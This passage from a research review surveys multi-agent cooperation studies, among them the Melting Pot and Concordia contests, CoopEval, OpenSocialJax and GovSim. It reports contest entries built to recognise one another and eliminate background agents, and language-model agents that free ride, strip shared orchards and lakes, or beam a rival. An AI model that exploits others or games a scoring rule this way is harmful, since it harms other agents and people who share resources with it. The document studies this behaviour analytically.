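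In Territory: Rooms, the same team's focal agents began with a set sequence of turns and beam shots, so a neighbour that did not perform it had to be a background agent. The focal agents then kept out of the background agents' firing range, took their walls and tried to remove them from the game. At least two other leading teams programmed ways for their agents to recognise one another. A fourth team wrote that the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma world was to cooperate with focal agents and defect against background agents. It could not get its agents to distinguish the two using the images they received, so it trained them to cooperate with everyone.

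Trivedi and colleagues found that when a team's focal agents earned high returns, the background agents often earned low ones, especially with rule-based entries. Videos of one game show two focal agents removing the only background agent and then dividing the territory. The effects of focal agents recognizing one another were sometimes milder. In a Clean Up scenario with bots that clean if someone else starts, focal agents lined up to identify one another, got the bots cleaning and then left to eat while the bots kept the river clean.

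The organisers drew three lessons:

- They had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background agents, but had not allowed for people writing the rules by hand. The hand-coded entries were tailored more closely to the focal score than the learned ones.
- The ranking averaged scores across worlds, so a team could win by excelling in a few of them. The top two teams did very badly in some worlds. Ranking teams within each world would have prevented this, and more varied test scenarios would also have helped.
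- Several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than a single score.

The third lesson could have been learned before the contest, because Leibo and colleagues had proposed background returns as a secondary measure in 2021 and shown how to calculate them.

### The 2024 Concordia contest

In the Concordia simulator, agents write what they want to do in ordinary language, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held in this simulator in late 2024. As in Melting Pot, agents met unfamiliar players as residents and as visitors. The held-out scenarios also changed the time, place and number of players.

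The contest had five worlds. In the one closest to a public goods game, workers choose whether to strike or keep earning. If enough of them strike, the boss raises everyone's wages, but each worker would rather leave the striking to others. In another, the elders of two villages negotiate a defensive alliance against raiders and have to keep the support of their own villagers. In the third, merchants haggle over fruit, and in the fourth, friends who like different pubs try to end up in the same one. The last is a reality show in which contestants talk and then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

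Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. The teams wrote only the code around the language model, such as the code for memory, calculations and the questions put to the model before each move. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams could not buy an advantage. The contest therefore compared ways of directing one small model and did not test groups that mix models. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports that results in mixed groups vary greatly from pair to pair.

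The average agent scored 0.426, where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in each scenario and 1 is the highest. A language model assigned the scores based on how events turned out for each agent, and the organisers had filled some scenarios with uncooperative players to see whether agents would adapt. The score therefore doesn't measure how often agents cooperated.

Only five agents did clearly better than a preset baseline called the rational agent. The others were statistically similar to it or worse. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, an organisers' post from March 2025, counts 15 submissions ahead of the best baseline. Fifteen entries did rank above the rational agent, but for most of them the lead was too small to rule out chance.

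Smith and colleagues labelled each scenario in advance with the abilities they thought it would require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion.

Several entrants reported that their agents scored much higher on the development scenarios than in the final evaluation, which included 14 held-out scenarios. One possible cause, according to Smith and colleagues, is that teams overfitted their agents to the scenarios they could practise on. Entrants also complained that the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which may explain some of the drop.

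The agents' rankings changed when they faced different strangers. The five best entries and the rational-agent baseline played one another in a final. Megamind, which picks one of several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents, had ranked first on the held-out scenarios but came last in the final, below the baseline. The winner, an agent by Taehun Cha that looked for common ground while considering its own expected profit, had ranked fourth on those scenarios.

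These rankings are based on Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. In the final, Cha's agent finished 128 points ahead of Megamind, which came last. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Cha's agent would beat Megamind about 68 percent of the time. Three other ranking methods also put Cha's agent first, but they put Megamind fourth of the six rather than last.

Some Concordia entrants tried to recognize particular kinds of partner, which had worked in Melting Pot. One agent looked for clones of itself to cooperate with, and another changed its strategy when it detected possible colluders. Both finished below the rational agent. Recognition may have been harder in conversation than with a set sequence of moves on a grid, or the small model may have handled it badly. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that language models differ drastically in how they respond when told how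 similar their partner is.

### Lack of skill or the wrong score?

The scoring in the Melting Pot contest explains much of how the leading programs behaved. Their designers made them treat familiar and unfamiliar players differently, which raised their scores. It would be a mistake to conclude from this behaviour that agents trained for other purposes will attack strangers, or from the high scores that these programs would make good partners.

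The scoring explains much less about the 15 finalists that stayed below the best baseline. They had the same incentive to exploit strangers and still earned less, so they probably lacked skill. Part of what they lacked may have been skill at the game rather than at cooperation. Even one of the six best teams mixed up the codes for red and blue berries, discovered the mistake on the last day and did poorly in Allelopathic Harvest as a result. The organisers could further separate the effect of the scoring from lack of skill by ranking the entries again on both focal and background returns. An entry that did well on both would show that an agent can prosper among those strangers without harming them.

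Concordia's scoring is a less likely explanation for the poor results. Its designers aimed for scenarios where an agent could do well only by finding mutual gains, and scores fell where the scenarios demanded more social ability. But the language model, Gemma 2, was a large part of the problem. Agents lost track of their tasks, acted differently from what they had just said and sometimes produced no usable output. Gemma 2 was small even in 2024 and is far behind the models that companies now use for agents. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer models, so the score of 0.426 is weak evidence about current agents.

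The closest recent evidence comes from much simpler games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, on four social dilemmas with payoffs set out in a table. One of the four was a three-player public goods game, and every model played with every other model. The results below are scaled so that 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate.

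| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One-off game | 0.07 |
| Repeated game with the same partners | 0.59 |
| New partners each round, with their recent moves visible | 0.32 |
| New partners each round, with their earlier partners' moves visible too | 0.23 |
| One-off game in which players can delegate to a mediator | 0.70 |
| One-off game with binding contracts | 0.80 |

Payoffs were much lower when partners changed, even though the agents could see how each new partner had behaved before. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, because the averages for repeated games, with the same or new partners, have margins of error of 0.10 to 0.14.

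Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, and in most of the one-off games a selfish player does that by defecting, so low payoffs there don't show a lack of skill. The drop with new partners is better evidence of one. Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players can sustain full cooperation in this setting too, as long as they can see enough of one another's past and are likely enough to play again, so the agents missed gains they could have made. In the public goods game, models other than Gemini free rode at least half the time in the first round with new partners, before anyone had given them a reason to. However, universal defection is also a stable outcome, so an agent that expects strangers to defect isn't necessarily making a mistake by defecting first.

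People also cooperate less with changing partners. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), they cooperated in 56.1 percent of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent when partners were shuffled. Most of the language models in that study showed no such drop. The largest drop was 5 percentage points, in a Gemma model, and a Qwen model cooperated in every round in both conditions. An agent that cooperates whatever its partner does is as easy to exploit as Leibo and colleagues' reward-sharing agents were. Cooperating often with strangers is therefore good evidence of skill only if the agent also stops cooperating with those who take advantage of it.

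The best results in CoopEval came from one-off games in which the players could make binding contracts. Each agent proposed a contract that set payments for particular actions. The players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if they accepted it. Because the payments were guaranteed, agents had less need to predict what strangers would do. But such contracts, like reward exchange, need enforcement and a common unit of payment.

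## Does cooperation survive when the rules and the mix of agents change?

An agent in deployment may have to learn how a shared system works while it is still finding out how the others behave. Agents in Melting Pot met strangers in worlds they had practised in, and those in CoopEval could read the payoffs from a table. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on both kinds of learning together, in versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules that change from game to game. The models learned many of the rules and often earned more as a result, but they did not keep cooperating.

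### Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules

In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades. An agent has to turn dark waste into medium, medium into light, and light into clean water, and each step needs the right tool. Agents make tools by picking up two parts in order from four kinds of station, which allows 16 ordered pairs. Only seven pairs work. Five each clear light waste of a different colour, one lightens medium waste, and one lightens dark waste. There are 16 × 15 × … × 10 = 57,657,600 ways to assign these functions to the pairs. Agents have to fire tools at waste to learn which pairs work.

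In OpenHarvest, apples come in five colours and pass through three stages of ripeness before they rot. For each colour, hidden rules rank the stages in two ways: by how much reward an apple gives and by how fast the tree recovers after picking. Each of these ten rankings has six possible orders, so there are 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 rule sets. Picking at the most rewarding stage may also make the tree recover slowest. As in Commons Harvest, a picked apple grows back only if others still hang nearby.

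The researchers draw one set of rules and one map, and five copies of the same model play five trials of up to 400 steps with them. The world resets between trials, but the rules and map stay the same. Software records what each agent learns from its own actions. Each agent also writes notes on how to play, and after each trial it condenses them into a short list that it carries forward. Agents cannot talk to one another, and each sees only its own score and the area around it. The researchers tested eight models, from the small Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, using three random seeds (three rule sets and maps) per game.

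The researchers hid rules about tools and payoffs from the agents but explained the dilemma. They told the agents that cleaning helps everyone, that a patch picked bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial, and that each agent's score counted only its own apples. An agent that stripped a patch had therefore been told what would follow.

### Learning the rules did not secure cooperation

Agents learned nearly all the tool recipes they would ever know in the first two trials of OpenCleanup. Every model's team then ate its first apple sooner:

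| Model | First apple, trial 1 (step) | First apple, trials 2–5 (step) | OpenHarvest payoffs known by the end | OpenHarvest apples picked at the best-paying stage | OpenHarvest return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 157 | 47 | 76% | 72% | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 145 | 74 | 78% | 52% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 209 | 179 | 72% | 46% | 9.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 142 | 94 | 63% | 42% | 8.9 |
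| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 299 | 188 | 76% | 37% | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 237 | 153 | 73% | 37% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 390 | 257 | 69% | 37% | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 170 | 75 | 71% | 35% | 8.3 |

Almost every model's return in OpenCleanup rose from the first trial to the second, but several models' returns then drifted back down. Over the same trials, the cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents. Guo and colleagues measured this with the effective number of cleaners, 1 / Σᵢ sᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the waste cleared. If five agents clear 20 cells each, the effective number is 1 / (5 × 0.2²) = 5. If two agents clear 50 each and the others clear none, it is 2. If one clears 80 and the other four clear 5 each, it is about 1.5, even though all five did some cleaning.

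The number fell for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, whose agents were slow to learn the tools. A fall can mean free riding or a sensible division of work, so the researchers also checked the total amount of cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 cleaned about as much in the last trial as in the second, and their returns held steady or rose. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek cleaned less and earned less, which suggests free riding.

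The total is more reliable evidence, because the effective number appears to count only the final step of cleaning. In one GPT-6-Sol game, an agent saw one teammate lighten dark waste 4 times, another lighten medium waste 11 times and a third clear 12 light cells. Counting only cleared cells would credit only the third teammate, although all three were cleaning.

The agents' notes show how free riding began. In one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent ate 39 apples in the second trial without firing a tool or entering the river, while another cleared 49 cells and ate nothing. The first agent concluded that putting the orchard first had worked. Since agents see only their own rewards, it could not know that a teammate had eaten nothing.

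In OpenHarvest, every team emptied the orchard before the trial ended. Claude's teams took much longer than the others and lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of Claude's agents concluded that saving apples was not worthwhile because other agents would eat them. The other agents were copies of the same model and had reached the same conclusion, so each agent's pessimism helped make the others' expectations come true.

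Restraint also explains less of Claude's lead than its longer-lasting orchards suggest. Claude and DeepSeek agents knew the same share of the payoffs, but Claude agents earned 0.84 points per apple and DeepSeek agents 0.62. Dividing each group's return per agent by its points per apple gives about 16 apples per Claude agent and 14 per DeepSeek agent, so most of the difference in return came from picking apples at the right stage.

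### One cooperator among four others

The researchers then put five different models on one team: Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6-Sol, and the Flash versions of DeepSeek and GLM. In OpenCleanup, Claude kept cleaning and its share of the work grew, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. Claude earned far less than it had when it played with copies of itself, and the models that cleaned the least gained the most.

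Claude did the largest and least rewarding part of cleaning the river, but it had some help. In one game, according to its notes, three of the other agents lightened waste and only one never cleaned.

In OpenHarvest, the mixed team stripped the orchard as fast as teams of the other models did, and Claude's return fell to their level. After the second trial of one game, Claude wrote, "Apples held back mostly go to others." It still waited for apples to reach the stage with the highest reward, but it stopped leaving any to regrow. In another game, it used its beam, which takes the target out of play for 12 steps, on the agent that was stripping the most patches. It noted that one or two hits made no difference.

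These results come from one mix of models and three seeds per game, with the games drawn from tens of millions of possible rule sets. Claude was the only strong cooperator in the mix, so the experiment cannot show whether two strong cooperators would have saved the orchard. The agents also could not talk, so none could propose a rota or a limit on picking.

### Supplying a public good and protecting a shared stock

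The two outcomes differ because free riders in Clean Up eat the apples but do not make the river any dirtier, so the cleaner's effort still counts. In the orchard, they can eat the apples that a restrained agent has left. *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (2018) makes the same distinction between the two kinds of resource: the usual problem with a public good is getting enough of it provided, while with a common pool it is regulating access.

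Guo and colleagues checked the incentives by instructing some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator among four selfish agents earned more than an agent in an all-selfish group of five, because apples grow only if somebody cleans. Agents could therefore gain by free-riding on cooperators (greed), but had no incentive to defect when everyone else defected (fear). *Cooperation dynamics of generalized reciprocity in state-based social dilemmas* (2018) describes the simplest game of this type, the snowdrift game, in which a player does better by cooperating if the other defects. In OpenHarvest, agents earned more by being selfish, no matter how many of the others cooperated.

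However, one willing contributor is not always enough to supply a public good. In the SocialJax version of Clean Up, apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned. In a linear token game with five players and a multiplier of 1.6, a player who alone contributes 20 tokens gets back 6.4. A selfish player will supply the good alone only if its share of the benefit exceeds what it gives up.

The effect of the mix of agents on a shared stock is easiest to work out in GovSim, a text-based game in which five language-model agents fish a lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit, so the five agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely. If four of them take 20 each and the fifth takes nothing, the remaining 20 tons double to 40, but the fifth agent's restraint cannot stop the other four from taking all of it the next month. If instead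 one agent takes 20 every month and the other four take 10 each in the first month, the lake recovers to 80 tons. The four can then keep it returning to 80 every month by cutting their catch to 5 each, half of what they could take if all five were restrained.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues tested such mixes with two older models in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). DeepSeek-V3 fished sustainably when it played with copies of itself, and GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake at once.

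| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Average survival, in months (maximum 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 |

The agents could talk after each month's catch, and a lone GPT-4o-mini agent cut its catch after the others explained the danger of overfishing. But outnumbering the GPT-4o-mini agent was not always enough. Four GPT-4-turbo agents, which also fished sustainably among themselves, lasted only 3.7 months in a group with one GPT-4o-mini agent.

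An agent that overfishes by mistake is easier to deal with than one that does so deliberately. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) put one deliberately uncooperative agent in groups of four. Cooperative groups of GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini lasted all 12 rounds, but groups with the uncooperative agent lasted an average of 6.0 and 5.2 rounds, respectively.

The best mix of agents can also depend on how rich the environment is. In simulations reported in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), all-altruist groups did best in a harsh environment, while half-altruist, half-selfish groups did better in a rich one.

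### Letting the agents talk

Communication might have changed the OpenSocialJax results. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran a token game with groups of five agents, using models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3. On average, agents contributed something in 59 percent of decisions without communication, 70 percent with only private messages, and 92 percent with public messages.

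This measure is lenient because it counts a contribution of one token as cooperation. The estimates are also unstable. Groups of Gemini agents cooperated in 96 percent of decisions in one experiment without messages and in 55.5 percent in another with apparently identical settings. With five trials per set-up, the large average gain from public messages is believable, but the differences between individual models are much less believable.

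The same study tested mixed groups that could talk but had nobody to enforce contributions. Four Claude agents kept one Qwen agent contributing for all 20 rounds, although Qwen gave nothing when it played only with copies of itself and could not talk. But in groups that included both Qwen and Grok, both models' contributions gradually fell towards zero.

Communication helps most in games where cooperating is an agent's best choice as long as everyone else cooperates. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that in one such game, a stag hunt, one-word messages raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 percent in groups of four different models. The only obstacle in that game is doubt about whether the others will cooperate, which a believable promise removes. Such promises would help less in Clean Up, where expecting others to cooperate gives an agent a reason to free ride.

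Communication delays can also affect cooperation. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) delayed messages between agents playing a prisoner's dilemma. With moderate delays, agents began to exploit partners that were slow to respond, without being instructed to. With very long delays, cycles of exploitation became rarer and mutual cooperation partly recovered.

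### The same dilemma with other words or numbers

Changing the rules can disrupt cooperation even if the dilemma stays the same, and rewording the scenario can restore it. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the fishing game but changed the setting to a shared house where agents have to remove rubbish. Most models that had emptied the lake within two months kept the house habitable for the full 12. Some agents in the house version proposed taking turns, which none had done in the fishing game.

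Learning agents have a similar weakness with numbers. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, studied methods in which agents reward or penalise one another. One of these, called MATE, uses tokens of a fixed value x. In a prisoner's dilemma, let T be the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited. MATE makes cooperation worthwhile if

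x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3).

With payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, a token worth 1 is enough. If every payoff is ten times as large, the dilemma is the same but the token has to be worth 10.

The researchers rescaled rewards in four ways during training, in games that included a harvest game with 12 agents. MATE lost much of its cooperation in all but one case. Their method, DRIVE, uses the difference between agents' rewards instead of a fixed token. In the prisoner's dilemma, this swaps the payoffs of the exploiter and the exploited, whatever the reward scale. DRIVE kept agents cooperating apart from brief dips, but it requires them to report their rewards truthfully.

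Training on varied worlds may make agents more adaptable. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents for a two-player cooking game on a vast range of generated kitchens. These agents worked better with unfamiliar partners, including people, than agents that had trained with many partners in a single kitchen. However, both cooks received the same reward, so neither could gain by free riding. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works when agents can gain that way. Guo and colleagues also describe getting learning agents to adapt to OpenSocialJax's hidden rules as an open challenge.

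## Are language models that cooperate in these games responding to the incentives?

Language-model agents that keep a lake stocked may have worked out that overfishing now will leave them fewer fish later. They may also be splitting the catch equally out of habit, or doing what the instructions seem to ask. The lake stays stocked in all three cases, but how the agents behave when the stakes, the partners or the wording change will depend on why they cooperated.

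### GovSim and its successors

GovSim was the first common-pool simulation for language-model agents. It includes the fishing game in which DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake stocked and GPT-4o-mini emptied it. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models in three settings with the same mathematics: a lake, a pasture and a river that factories pollute. A run succeeded if the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs (53.3 percent). Most of the smaller models used up the resource almost at once. When a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the success rate fell to 33.3 percent.

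Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to agents not foreseeing the long-term effects of their catches. Agents did considerably better when given an extra sentence saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. This prompted them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did, but it also gave them the amount, so they had less to calculate. Curvo and colleagues later found that large models could sustain the lake with or without the sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. Agents that empty the lake may therefore be planning poorly rather than acting out of greed.

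Researchers have since tried newer models and different rules. In one game from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a GovSim variant about self-government, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted an average of 10.8 rounds, while groups of Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted 2.8. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that every GovSim agent has the same role and the same right to harvest, and studies groups with unequal power instead. These variations test whether groups can manage a resource. To find out whether agents respond to incentives, researchers have to change the incentives and see whether the agents' behaviour changes as a result.

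### Why self-play cannot reveal a habit

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* does this with a collective-risk game, which other researchers had devised to study climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool, and everyone then sees the contributions. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. A player who has contributed xᵢ in total can therefore expect

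- 40 − xᵢ if the pool reaches 120
- (1 − p)(40 − xᵢ) if it does not.

An equal split of the target costs each player 20 units, or 2 per round, and leaves 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player can expect 40(1 − p) units, where p is the risk. That is 36 at a risk of 10 percent and 4 at a risk of 90 percent. The two options are worth the same at a risk of 50 percent. At lower risks the group earns the most on average by contributing nothing, and at higher risks by contributing exactly 120.

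Suppose six copies of a model play at 90 percent risk and each contributes 2 units every round. They reach the target exactly, which is the best possible result. A model that had weighed the risk would play this way, but so would one that always splits the target equally, regardless of the risk. Lowering the risk to 10 percent would distinguish them, because the first model would stop contributing while the second would continue. Zero risk would be an even clearer test, because contributions would then benefit nobody.

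### Contributions when nothing was at stake

The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models. The table gives the average contribution per player in self-play, out of 40 units. For the last three columns, the researchers told each player in the prompt that it was in a paid experiment and that only its own final payoff mattered.

| Model | Usual prompt, no risk | Usual prompt, 10% and 90% risk combined | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk |
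|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the usual prompt, four of the five models contributed about as much at zero risk as at any other level. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, stopped contributing at zero risk but contributed the same amount at 10 percent as at 90. Neither caution nor generosity explains contributing when there is no risk. Steady contributions at positive risk are not necessarily a mistake, because a very cautious player might give up 20 units to avoid even a 10 percent chance of losing everything. In an earlier experiment with the same game, people did respond to the level of risk. Half of the groups met the target when the risk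 was 90 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent.

The usual prompt encouraged contributions by calling the pool a "climate account", saying that the group "must" reach the target and not stating the player's own goal. At zero risk, neutral wording made little difference, but stating the goal made a large difference for every model that had been contributing, except Grok. Some of the models' apparent habit of contributing may therefore come from treating the target as their goal when the prompt gives them no other. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from low contributions at low risk to the full equal share at high risk.

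Lack of understanding doesn't explain the rest. When the researchers asked in separate calls which plan would earn more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna usually answered correctly and adjusted their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same.

Success rates alone don't show how much players contributed. Gemini and Grok groups both reached the target in every game, but Gemini players kept 20 units on average and Grok players kept 5. Qwen players typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six players doing that contribute 108 units, 12 short of the target, and Qwen groups reached it in only 2 percent of games.

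### Scripted partners

In 1,000 of the 3,950 games, one model played with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the group can't reach the target, because the model can add at most 40 units. If they always contribute 4 units each round, their 200 units meet the target without the model's help. In both cases the model does best by keeping everything, but none of the five models did so. The models played perfectly in 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best choice was to contribute an equal share.

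A model that doesn't know its partners are scripted may have good reason to contribute early, so contributions after the outcome is settled are better evidence that it contributes out of habit. With partners who never contributed, Qwen wasted 12.1 units per game after the target had become unreachable. With partners who always gave 4, Grok wasted 16.2 after the pool was full. The other three models wasted about 1 unit or less. The prompt did not show the running total, so some of the waste may be bad arithmetic.

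The models adjusted their contributions to their partners. In games with partners who always gave the same amount, the type of partner accounted for 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. The level of risk, including its interaction with partner type, accounted for at most 5 percent. For a player who always made the best response, risk would have accounted for half of the variation.

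These habits can conflict when different models play together. Groups of only Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. When agents split the target exactly equally, the group falls short if one of them skips the last round.

### Which model would spread

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* uses the measured payoffs to simulate populations of different sizes in which agents tend to copy whichever model earns more. Everyone in a group shares the same pool and the same risk, so the player who contributes least earns the most unless catastrophe is certain.

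In a population of six, which forms a single group, selection favoured Qwen, the model that contributed least relative to its partners. At 90 percent risk, the selected groups reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent if a model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. In this larger population, Qwen agents whose groups had failed had to compete with agents from groups that had succeeded. Selection switched from Qwen to Gemini at a population of only seven or eight agents. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen in both the population of six and the population of 30.

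The winner also depends on which models compete and how strongly agents favour higher earners. Even so, a company that ranked agents only against their own teammates might keep the ones that hold their teams back.

### A game in which better returns raised contributions

Models sometimes respond to the size of an incentive. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran a three-player public goods game with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Each agent either put in 10 units or kept them, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 before sharing them out. All three models contributed more often at higher multipliers.

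A player who contributes 10 units loses 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 units overall, depending on the multiplier, so a selfish player in a single round would contribute nothing at any of these multipliers. The agents behaved as if cooperation were worthwhile when they would lose little by it. They had help from worked examples of the payoffs in the prompt, whereas agents in the collective-risk game had to work out expected values themselves. The evidence is also limited, with six to ten runs per condition.

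### Wording and default values

Rewording a problem can change what language models choose even when the incentives stay the same, which suggests that incentives alone don't govern the choice. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) had 82 models vote between two options. Anyone who chooses A survives, but anyone who chooses B dies if B is in the minority. One version of the prompt stressed that A keeps the voter safe, and the other stressed that everybody survives if most people choose B. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of responses to the first version and 68.8 percent of those to the second.

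Wang and Zhang call B the cooperative choice, but everyone also survives if everyone chooses A, so the vote is a poor model of a public good. It is better evidence of how much wording matters than of how cooperative the models are. The effect of wording varied by developer. Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek models went from choosing it 25 percent of the time to 35 percent.

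Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, measured how much suggesting a value, as software often does by filling in a default, raised the probability that a model would choose it. In their common-pool game, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens. The group earns the most when each takes about 11.5, but a selfish player takes about 18 when the others do the same. The resource is worthless if the total exceeds 92.

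Averaged over seven models and six suggested values, the probability rose by 70 percentage points when the prompt said the value was pre-filled and the player could keep it or choose another, and by 42 points when the prompt told the player to select whatever number it preferred. In a threshold public goods game, the increases were 43 and 15 points.

Individual models changed more. With a suggestion of 26 tokens, Qwen3.5-9B chose 26 with probability 0.90 under the first wording and 0.00 under the second. Taking 26 doesn't follow from any strategy, and four players who each took that many would destroy the resource. However, these models answered without reasoning first and played only one round. Agents that work through the payoffs might rely less on a suggestion.

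### Payoff scale and language

Learning agents that rewarded one another with fixed-value tokens lost much of their cooperation when researchers rescaled the payoffs. Language models are also sensitive to the size of the payoffs. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which players tried to minimise penalties. They multiplied every penalty by the same factor, from 0.01 to 1,000, which changes the units but not the incentives.

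Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27 percent of decisions at the scale where it cooperated least and 91 percent at the scale where it cooperated most. GPT-5.4 Nano ranged from 44 to 68 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 68 to 87 percent. The rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B each varied by less than 10 percentage points. The models' rates often changed in opposite directions, so their combined average varied by only 15 points.

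Scale even changed the effect of direct instructions. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt said "You are selfish" than when it said "You are cooperative". At larger scales, Claude and Gemini followed the instructions, while Qwen and Grok still did the reverse. Han and colleagues could not determine why. One possible reason is that the prompt described a criminal interrogation, where being "cooperative" might mean helping the police.

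They also ran the game in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Within each model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and English showed the largest effect in four of the five models. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties while telling players to maximise a reward, so some differences may come from this contradiction rather than the language. Huynh and colleagues compared only English and Vietnamese in their public goods game. Cooperation usually fell faster in Vietnamese, although Mistral Large cooperated almost equally in both languages when told to be cooperative.

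### Longer memory

Deployed agents often keep long records of past dealings. In theory, such records make cooperation easier to sustain, because players can reward and punish past behaviour. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested seven models in four games of up to 500 rounds, with a 99 percent chance of another round each time. They varied only how many past rounds the agents could see. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95 percent or more in the other ten. These are the cooperation rates in the three-player public goods game:

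| Model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8% | 74% | 75% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 44% | 20% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |

The content of the history mattered more than its length. In a trust game where agents could see 80 rounds of history, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. Agents with long histories seem to have kept reacting to old defections when they could have gained by starting afresh.

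GPT-OSS-120B looks fairly cooperative when given two rounds of history but almost entirely uncooperative when given 80, although the payoffs and the chance of playing again are the same. A short test would miss this drop in cooperation.

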